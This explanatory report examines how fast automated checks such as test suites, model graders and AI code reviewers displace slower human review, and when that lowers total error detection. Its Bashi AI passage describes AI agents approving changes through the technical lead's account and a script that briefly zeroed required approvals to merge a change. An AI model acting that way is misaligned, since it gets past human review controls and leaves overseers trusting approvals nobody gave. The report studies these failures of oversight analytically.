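# When fast automated checks replace slower ground-truth review in AI development

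## Fast checks, slow review and what it means for one to displace the other

People who build AI systems, or who use AI to write software, try to find errors before anyone relies on the result. A *fast check* is an automated test of an AI system or its output that takes so little time and money that developers can run it on everything, such as a suite of tests for a piece of code or a scored set of questions for a language model. *Slow review* takes more time and money but examines more directly what developers care about. An engineer reads the code, a specialist spends days trying to make a model misbehave, or a company gives the product to real users for a month and looks at what happened.

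Most teams use both fast checks and slow review, but when the fast check seems reliable, people and AI agents tend to do less of the slow review. This reduction is *displacement*. It is sometimes sensible, though it can also leave a team catching fewer errors than it did with slow review alone.

Both kinds of check are meant to determine the *ground truth*, which is whether the output is right or the system works in use. Slow review comes closer to it but can err, so a reviewer's verdict should not be treated as the truth itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked maintainers of three open-source projects (the people who decide what goes into the code) to judge 47 human-written changes that those projects had already accepted. Without knowing where the changes came from, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Taste explains part of the gap, since on average they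 rated the changes about 90% of the way to acceptable.

### One change, from pull request to failure

Software teams usually submit a change to a code base as a *pull request*, a proposal to be checked before anyone merges it into the main version. Submitting it typically starts *continuous integration*, a service that automatically builds the software and runs the tests. A failed test can block the merge. Traditionally a colleague also reads the change and approves it.

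LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) illustrates how this can go wrong with a scenario at a payments company. An AI assistant reworks the service that sends money out and adds an idempotency key, a unique token sent with each request so that a retry does not pay the same person twice. The idea is sound, but the assistant puts the key in the request's header, and the outside payment provider accepts it only in the body. Every unit test (a test of one small piece of code on its own) passes because the tests run against a mock, a stand-in for the provider's real system. In use, the service drops payments without crashing or showing an error.

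Suppose also that nobody had read the change. The test suite accepted a change that contained an error, which is a *false pass*. The error then got past every other check and reached use, which makes it an *escaped error*. A human reader might have missed it too, since the code looked clean and the fault lay in an assumption about somebody else's system. One of LeadDev's remedies is a contract test, which calls the provider's live interface instead of the mock. This is another automated check, so fixing a false pass doesn't always require more human review.

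Across many changes, three rates are useful. The *detection rate* is the share of all errors that a check or set of checks catches before release. *Coverage* is the share of items that slow review examines. *Overlap* is the extent to which slow review would also catch the errors that the fast check catches. Tests that catch only what a careful reader would spot add nothing to a full reading, but tests that catch crashes complement a reader who catches misunderstood requirements.

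Human review of AI-written code can be rare. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects. About 61% had no review, and AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so humans took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

The same data suggest that this may not be displacement. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so most changes had no human reviewer regardless of who wrote them. However, about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

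Trends in review are also hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different collection of projects, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. It also found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. To show that a fast check has displaced review, a team therefore needs a fixed definition of review and a record of how much review it did before the check was introduced.

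### Where the pairs occur

| Under test | Fast check | Slow review | What the fast check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code change | Test suite | Code inspection by an engineer | Requirements that nobody turned into a test |
| A model's answers or an agent's work | Model grader | Human raters or subject experts | Subtle faults of quality or fact |
| How useful a model or product is | Benchmark | Field trial with real users and tasks | Conditions absent from the benchmark |
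| Dangerous abilities or behaviour | Automated safety evaluation | Expert testing | Routes to harm that the test's designers did not foresee |

The best-measured pair of fast check and slow review is test suites and code inspection. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. The tasks are real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed. Even after correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have rejected roughly half of the passing ones.

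However, the maintainers rejected some changes for style or untidiness rather than for failing to work, so half is not the false-pass rate. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so current models may do better.

A *model grader* is a language model used to judge another model's output. It can handle free-form answers that no simple rule could mark, but it needs calibration, meaning that somebody compares its grades with those of human experts and adjusts it until they agree. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that occasional human review is enough once this system is robust, so it recommends displacing slow review on that condition. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading by hand to using model graders that people periodically recalibrate.

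Whether a check counts as fast depends partly on what it replaces. A benchmark is a fast substitute for evidence from real use. Anthropic warns that automated evaluations "can create false confidence" if they do not match the way people really use the product. One alternative it lists is the A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results over days or weeks. An A/B test is slower than a benchmark, but the figure it produces, such as how many users come back, can itself become a quick substitute for a longer study of whether the product helped those users.

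OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs a growing suite of automated safety evaluations with expert-led studies that check whether the suite measures the right things.

### Why developers want fast checks

Slow review takes up skilled people's time. Drawing on earlier studies, *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that code review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations, and that useful comments on a pull request often take more than 24 hours to arrive. The AI code reviewer described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per pull request. This is expensive for an automated check, but it still counts as a fast one because Anthropic can run it on nearly every pull request without taking up much of an engineer's time.

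Cheap automated checks also let developers measure a model on more questions. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few that experts grade by hand, even if the automatic grades are slightly less reliable. More questions help with random grading mistakes, which tend to average out, but they don't correct systematic ones, such as a grader always overlooking the same kind of error.

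Automated evaluations also help teams keep up with the pace of releases, because a team can run them on every change to its product. According to Anthropic's guide, when a new model comes out, teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while those without them face weeks of testing.

The newest pressure on slow review is the number of changes. Engineers at Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into the company's shared repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which summarises a post by the company. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

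Few organisations are in that position, but many are under some strain. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

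Some teams have concluded that they lose more by waiting for a human reviewer than by fixing mistakes afterwards. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. People on the team may review pull requests but do not have to. Lopopolo explains that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where agents produce less. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, which matters a good deal to the argument because some mistakes, such as a missing payment or a model helping someone do harm, are harder to correct.

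### When replacing slow review does harm

This report examines the claim that a team that adds a fast automated check may cut slow review by more than the check makes up for. The two together then catch a smaller share of errors than slow review used to catch alone. This can happen even when the fast check is useful in itself.

Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 equally serious errors. Engineers read every change and catch 60. The team then adds tests that catch 50 errors, including 40 that the readers also catch, so the total rises to 70. The team now cuts back to reading one change in five. If the errors are spread evenly, the readers catch 12, but the tests have already caught 8 of those, so the total falls to 54. If the team had kept reading half of the changes, the total would have been 60, the same as before the tests were added, for half the reading time. The result depends on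 how many errors the tests catch, what share of changes engineers still read, and how many errors both methods catch. Replacement is *justified* when total detection holds or rises, and *harmful* when it falls.

A fast check can also simply be inaccurate, which is a different problem. OpenAI has pointed out that tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict, because they were written to validate one specific change and not every correct solution. Anthropic's guide gives a starker example. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Rejecting good work wastes effort and makes a model look less capable than it is, but it doesn't let errors through.

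Even when an error reaches users, that does not show that fast checks displaced slow review. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, its coding agent. The software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Slow review took place but missed the bug, which got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. In the same period, Anthropic shipped an instruction to make the agent less wordy, after weeks of testing in which its chosen evaluations found no decline. A broader set later showed a 3% drop. The original evaluations were too narrow, but Anthropic's account mentions no cut in slow review because of them.

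The Claude Code team may have been justified in replacing some of its human review with automated checks. When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer in March 2026, people still decided whether to approve pull requests. By October, @IT recounts, an automatic classifier was sorting changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval once the automated reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. The team also watches its revert and incident rates, because it reasons that a rise would mean people were only spending the time saved on reading code on repairing it instead.

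These are good signs, but they don't measure the detection rate. Teams normally revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the revert rate leaves out unnoticed errors. The rate would also fall if a growing proportion of changes were small and safe, even if checking hadn't improved. If volume exactly doubled and the rate fell by exactly 40%, the team was reverting a fifth more changes than before. Code review also helps people understand the code, and a team can lose that understanding even if its detection rate holds steady. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, roughly 90% of which Claude writes.

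Monperrus thinks that little would be lost by dropping mandatory human review. The paper cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviewers seldom catch deep logical faults, and argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass. Where that is true, slow review was already catching few faults, so removing it lets few more through. METR's results are a reason not to assume this everywhere, because the maintainers caught some changes that passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. However, METR paid those maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews, and a busy colleague may read less closely. Monperrus also concedes that the AI reviewer in the proposed substitute may miss the faults that the AI writer tends to make when both come from the same family of models. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations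 rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote.

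## How a fast check's good record leads to less slow review

When tests keep passing and few problems turn up in use, a team's slow review can weaken in four ways. The team can drop the rule that requires a review, let the work grow beyond what its reviewers can handle, review less thoroughly, or carry out reviews and ignore the results. Each of these shows up differently in the records.

A reduction in human review is easiest to trace when a team permanently changes its rules, because a class of code changes starts to merge without human approval from a certain date. Anthropic's exemption for low-risk changes is an example. Temporary rule changes are harder to spot. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. A script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one code change and restored the setting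 ten seconds later. GitHub, which hosts the code, displays only the current settings, so the evidence came from saved transcripts of AI agents' sessions. A team can also keep its rule but let software meet it, since GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the required number.

Growing volume reduces review coverage without anyone deciding to cut it, because reviewers read as much as before while agents write more. As one practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues put it, "Reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", while each developer's AI output multiplies. The records then contain a steady number of reviews and a rising number of merges. The fast check's good record makes the team willing to merge the remaining changes unread. If the team still insists on a review for every change, the queue grows or reviewers spend less time on each change.

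Lighter review is hard to detect because an approval looks the same however closely the reviewer read. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji about reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). The same engineer put almost no effort into re-approving a change after a routine update, yet GitHub counts that as another approval. The indirect signs of lighter review are fewer comments per review and fewer requests for changes. Elapsed time is a poor indicator because it includes the time a change spent waiting in a queue.

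Finally, a team can review carefully and then overrule the reviewer, as OpenAI did when it released an update to its GPT-4o model despite some expert testers' misgivings. The evidence of this is a warning or condition that the team ignored when it released the work. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. Both changes were merged without the fix. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the condition appeared only in the text of the reviews.

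### When checking less makes sense

Doing less slow review isn't necessarily a lapse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a worker who receives drafts from an AI system and has to decide how long to check each one. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who sees only outputs that have passed a fast check. The model has five quantities:

- q is the probability that a draft contains an error that matters.
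- V is the number of minutes the worker spends checking.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the worker has found it.
- c is the number of minutes that a missed error costs later, often to somebody else.

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k). When k is 5, for example, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is therefore

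V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/k)

The first term is the checking time. The second is the repair time that every error would cost if the worker found it, and the third is the extra cost of the errors that the worker misses. More checking raises the first term and lowers the third. The total is smallest at the point where one more minute of checking would save exactly one minute later, which gives

V = k ln(q/q*), where q* = k/(c − R)

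Here ln is the natural logarithm and q* is a threshold. If q is below q*, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formula gives these results:

| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
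|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column shows that as long as drafts are bad enough to be worth checking, improving the AI system saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that escape. The worker checks better drafts less, which cancels out the drop in draft errors. Escaped errors fall only once the error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops.

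The strongest case for replacing slow review is that it can take more time than it saves. Suppose that 0.5% of outputs that pass a fast check still contain an error. The first minute of slow review would find about 18% of those errors, which saves an average of 0.53 minutes per output later on. That is less than the minute it takes, so any slow review would lose the team time that could go to riskier work.

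The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does. If that harm is a hundred times greater, the threshold falls to about 0.008%, and the same outputs again need slow review. The threshold also depends on how quickly reviewers find the faults that matter. If they take a very long time, k is large and the threshold rises. Monperrus's argument for ending mandatory human code review can be read this way.

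The formula makes strong assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the chance of finding an error follows that curve. When Lijo tried other curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate.

The most important assumption here is that the worker knows q, the share of errors among the outputs that passed the fast check. The check's pass rate can't supply q, so somebody has to review a sample of those outputs. Lijo calculates that a team needs 352 reviewed drafts without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Relying on the absence of complaints can also mislead a team. A team that cuts slow review will usually find fewer errors because fewer people are looking, so the fast check's record improves even if the check is no more accurate.

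### What too much trust costs

Suppose a worker believes errors are m times rarer than they are. If the true error rate is high enough that the worker still does some checking, checking time falls by k ln m minutes and m times as many errors escape. The net loss is k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

With the example's values and tenfold over-trust, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra escaped errors cause an average loss of 45 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The saving appears on the worker's timesheet, while the loss may fall on another team months later. A worker who instead believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo's exact figures depend on the shape of the detection curve, but whatever the shape, over-trust never makes a worker check more or let fewer errors through.

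Lijo tested this by having AI reviewers check short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. The figures came from filings made after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

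In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked every brief and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, the reviewer made seven fewer lookups on average, and in 29 of 40 reviews it made none. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values in the instructions, the false record saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors.

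Skipping the full check was reasonable given the stated 3% error rate, but that rate was wrong. If only 3% of briefs had contained an error, a full check would have taken 27 minutes, while skipping it would have lost an expected 18. The reviewer was still as good at recognising errors, and it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one, but it looked up lines less often. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures remained in 17.5% of briefs.

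The reviewers also differed from the formula, which predicts that checking should taper off as drafts improve. In a related test, 96% of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine. If other AI reviewers behave like this, a modest improvement in a fast check's reported record could stop slow review altogether.

The experiment is not evidence about how people behave, because the behaviour came from one AI model following costs written into its instructions, and the errors were artificial. In the same experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. A full check was worthwhile only above 4.5%, so at these stakes a team could have skipped the review.

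### What happened when projects adopted automated checks

Researchers studied how automation affects human review before coding agents were common. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) examined 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis-CI, then the most popular continuous integration service. After the change, developers discussed pull requests less but did not update them correspondingly less, so they seemed to be doing the same work with less discussion. The hope had been that tests would handle routine faults and reviewers would turn to harder questions.

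Less conversation might mean that reviewers had relaxed, or that the service now made comments they would otherwise have had to make. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence on both. It studied 1,194 projects that adopted a bot that comments on each pull request with its test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. It compared the year before adoption with the year after in each project, looking for a sudden jump or a change in trend. Projects merged more pull requests after adoption and rejected fewer. Comments on merged pull requests rose slightly at first, then declined month by month.

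That decline was small. On the study's logarithmic scale, comments rose by 0.023 at adoption and then fell by 0.002 a month, so the decline took about a year to cancel the initial rise. The study is better evidence that bots change what people discuss than that they greatly reduce the amount of review.

Wessel and colleagues also asked 12 open-source developers to explain the pattern. Eight said that the bots had changed the focus of discussion. One recalled a maintainer who kept having to write that tests were missing, until the bot did it for her. Nothing is lost when she stops writing those comments, because the bot makes the same ones. Another developer suggested that people might become "a bit overdependent on bots" and trust them too much. Several also thought that contributors fixed problems themselves after reading the bot's comment, which would leave reviewers with better code and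 less to say about it.

Other results from this period suggest that fast checks did not displace review in a harmful way. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analysed 578,000 automated builds and found that builds that passed were more likely to encourage new review activity on a pull request. Projects with frequent builds also kept up a steadier level of review over the years. This is compatible with the findings of Cassee and colleagues, because reviewers can take a passing build as a sign that a change is ready for them even in a project where they now say less. Vasilescu and Yu found that continuous integration let teams merge more outside contributions with no observable fall in code quality, so if their quality measure was sound, reviewers had not been catching much through the discussion that was lost.

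### How people review agents' code over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that reviewers relax with experience. The study covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents, made over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

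Reviewers also left fewer inline comments (those attached to a particular line of code). The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. However, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the study attributes mainly to queues rather than slower reading.

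Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust. They reason that reviewers who had only learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But in Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly learns that errors are rarer should spend less time looking for them, so lighter inspection fits justified trust as well as it fits habit. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. If the share of changes that deserved approval rose from 30% to 37%, a reviewer with unchanged standards would produce the same approval figures.

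Over the same months, approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. This could reflect growing trust in agents or improvements in the agents themselves, since all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, which counts against better agents as the whole explanation. However, experience and date are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. The study did not measure whether the code improved, and its authors acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did.

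A follow-up by two members of the team makes habituation look less likely, or at least milder. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their comments did not become less varied, less technically specific or less likely to ask for something concrete, and the average length stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers commented less often, but they seemed to pay as much attention as before when they did.

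In the 2,860 GitHub projects whose histories Agarwal and colleagues collected, the share of agent-written merges that went unreviewed fell from over half to near the human rate. Merging also slowed: the median agent-written pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. If a good record always led to less review, the unreviewed share should have risen.

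These findings can all be true. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether a review took place, while Yu and colleagues studied what happened during reviews. A project could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to reviewing nearly all of them, with each review lighter than before. The study periods also overlap by only about three months. Yu and colleagues followed people who had done at least ten reviews, so they left out the changes that nobody reviewed, which is where Agarwal and colleagues found the improvement.

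Measured review rates can depend on which projects are counted, even within one dataset. When Duma and colleagues counted only projects that also had human-written pull requests, the share of agent-written pull requests with no review fell from 61% to 29%, below the 35% for human-written ones. The rates also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person involved in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on average. For human-written ones, the author was the only person involved in 21.5%. Teams therefore get a second opinion from someone uninvolved less often than the review coverage figures suggest.

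Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is risky because the tests are themselves the fast check. A faulty test does not break the product directly, but it can cause false passes in every later change that relies on it.

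None of these studies of agents' code recorded how reliable each project's automated checks were, so they can't show that a good record caused the changes in review. Cassee and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues come closer, because they knew when each project adopted its check. None of the six studies measured how many errors went undetected.

### When an approval does not mean that a person looked

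All of this research depends on records of who reviewed what, and Manji's account of Bashi AI shows how misleading those records can be. The company has three engineers, including Manji, and was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' data. It required every change to the main version of the code to pass the automated tests and be approved by someone other than the change's author.

Slow review at Bashi AI increased sharply when measured by approvals. Before the team began working under the rule in late September 2026, about a third of merges had an approval from another person's account. Between 3 and 16 October, all 263 did, excluding routine bot updates. But 71 of the 263, or 27%, had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it. GitHub recorded each one as a colleague's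 work that the technical lead had approved.

An agent reviewed the engineer's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval, usually by running a script that approved a change only if every automated check had succeeded. The second opinion that the rule was meant to guarantee could therefore consist of an AI review and passing tests, both of them fast checks.

Manji decided some of the approvals for those 71 changes and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. Agents also helped review some of the other 192 merges. One of the two other engineers uses agents to read the code and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. This is real oversight, but it can miss whatever the agents missed.

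Even the fast check's record was wrong for a time. On 1 October, while the approval rule was suspended for emergency security work, a merge script logged four changes as having passed the tests. Three had failed, and the script had merged the fourth before its tests began. It had read a summary status instead of the required test's result.

The engineers' examples suggest what is missed when no person reviews a change before it is approved. One engineer ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated run had passed, "green by luck". The same engineer thought the least useful reviews only confirmed what the automated checks had already found. Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values.

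Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Reviewers who would approve only on a condition should formally request changes instead of approving with a note.

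## Calculating whether total error detection has risen or fallen

A team that knows how much slow review it has lost still has to work out whether its checks now catch fewer errors overall. To do this, it compares its detection rates before and after adopting the fast check.

Before the change, slow review worked alone. If its coverage was c₀ and it caught a share s of the errors in the items it examined, the detection rate was

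D₀ = c₀s

Afterwards, the fast check runs on everything and catches a share f of all errors, so a share 1 − f gets past it. Slow review now covers a share c₁ of the items. Of the errors in those items that the fast check passed, it catches a share u. The new detection rate is

D₁ = f + (1 − f)c₁u

The replacement is harmful if D₁ is lower than D₀.

In the earlier example of 100 errors, c₀ = 1, s = 0.60 and f = 0.50. The engineers catch 20 of the 50 errors that the tests miss, so u = 0.40. Total detection therefore rises from 50% with no review to 70% with full review, or two percentage points for every ten percentage points of review coverage.

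Setting D₁ equal to D₀ gives the break-even coverage, the least slow review that keeps detection where it was:

c* = (D₀ − f) / ((1 − f)u)

In the example, this is 0.10 / (0.50 × 0.40), or 50%. If f is already higher than D₀, the result is negative and the team could stop slow review without catching fewer errors. This is likely when there was little slow review to begin with. If people review 16% of changes, as Duma and colleagues found for agent-written pull requests, and catch 60% of the errors in them, D₀ is just under 10%, which is less than even a weak test suite catches.

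The answer is sensitive to the inputs. The table shows the break-even coverage when full slow review used to catch 60% of errors:

| Errors the fast check catches (f) | u = 0.30 | u = 0.40 | u = 0.50 | u = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 91% | 68% | 55% | 45% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 55% | 37% | 28% | 22% | 19% |

If a team believes its tests catch 55% of errors when they really catch 45%, it might review 28% of changes when it needs to review 68%. The team can estimate s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by giving them items with known errors. It can estimate f, the share that the fast check catches, by reviewing outputs that passed the check, but f may change once developers optimise against the check.

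The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly, so that reviewing a fifth of the items exposes a fifth of the errors. A team can do better by reviewing the riskiest items. In the example, if the riskiest fifth of changes contains half of the errors that the tests missed, reviewing that fifth is enough to break even. When a team selects items this way, c₁ should be the share of missed errors contained in the items it reviews.

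### Why slow review does worse on what the fast check missed

Using s in place of u is usually too optimistic, because some errors are hard for every method to find. A reviewer who catches 60% of all errors will usually catch less than 60% of those that are left.

Suppose that half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and that the fast check and slow review each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each alone would catch 50% of all errors. Out of 100 errors, the fast check leaves 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. Slow review then catches 4.5 of each, or 18% of what is left. Its catch rate for each type of error hasn't changed, but most of the errors that reach it are now hard.

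Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved the general rule in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They defined a fault's difficulty for each method as the probability that the method misses it. u is lower than s if the faults that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and higher if they tend to be easy for the other. In medical testing, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* similarly notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second detects fewer of the cases that the first missed.

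Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the rule with an experiment on railway signalling software. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs; 27 read the code and 36 ran tests. In the first program, readers caught 59% of all faults and, by the model's estimate, would have caught 58% of those that testing missed. In the second, the figures were 56% and 64%, so reading did better on the faults that testing missed. One fault in the second program was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of readers. The break-even coverage works out at 22% for the first program and 17% for the second. The students ran the tests by hand, so the figures are a guide to how code reading and manual testing complement each other, not to automated tests.

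The best recent figures for AI code reviewers come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people had found the other half later. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of all 1,000 bugs in its top five comments. Together, the human reviewers and the AI reviewer caught 82.1%. The humans therefore caught only about 36% of the bugs that the AI reviewer missed, compared with 50% of all the bugs.

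By the formula, a project with these figures could drop human review and still catch more bugs than its human reviewers did alone, though it would lose the ten points those reviewers add to what the AI reviewer catches. But the 50% partly reflects how the researchers built the collection, which also leaves out any bug that nobody found. On code from two large proprietary repositories, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues recommend skipping human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little damage.

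The same problem arises between fast checks, so a team with several of them should measure f for the whole set. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs. Each model was wrong on about a third of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one pair in 1,000, but all nine were wrong on 51. Kohli estimates that the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. A model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed about some of the pairs. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

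Adding a different kind of check catches more errors than repeating the same one. For the second railway program, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that two rounds of testing would miss 33% of faults, while one round of testing and one of reading would miss 18%.

### How adding a fast check can lower detection

Adding a fast check cannot lower the detection rate by itself. Let v be the share of the errors caught by the fast check that slow review would also catch. Then s = fv + (1 − f)u, because every error either fails the fast check or passes it. If the team reviews as many items as before, and as carefully, the change in detection is

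D₁ − D₀ = f(1 − c₀v)

Neither c₀ nor v can be more than 1, so the gain can't be negative. In the example, v is 0.80 and the gain is 0.50 × 0.20, or ten percentage points, which raises detection from 60% to 70%. Detection can fall only if the team reviews fewer items or reviews them less carefully.

Less careful review lowers u. If engineers in the example still read every change but catch only 20% of what the tests miss, instead of 40%, total detection falls back to 60%, the same as before the team had tests. If they review any less carefully, detection drops below that level, even though the team's records show 100% coverage.

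*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found this kind of loss of care in a controlled experiment with expert developers. Reviewers who saw an automated review before writing their own found barely any planted issues beyond those it had listed, and no more planted issues in total than reviewers who worked without it. This suggests that u was close to zero, in which case reading the code added almost nothing to the automated review. The automated reviews came from ChatGPT in 2024. A current model would list more of the issues, but that wouldn't necessarily make people look harder for the rest.

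### Weighting errors by what they cost

So far every error has counted the same, which can make a fast check look much better than it is. Suppose a batch of work contains 900 minor errors, which cost 1 unit each if they escape, and 100 severe errors, which cost 50 each. The fast check catches 80% of the minor errors and 10% of the severe ones. Slow review of every item catches 55% and 70%. Used alone, they compare as follows:

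| | Fast check | Slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors caught | 720 | 495 |
| Severe errors caught | 10 | 70 |
| All errors caught | 730 | 565 |
| Loss from minor errors that escape | 180 | 405 |
| Loss from severe errors that escape | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Total loss | 4,680 | 1,905 |

The fast check catches 165 more errors, but the errors it misses cause about two and a half times as much loss. It is worse whenever a severe error causes more than 3.75 times as much loss as a minor one, so the exact figure for a severe error hardly matters here.

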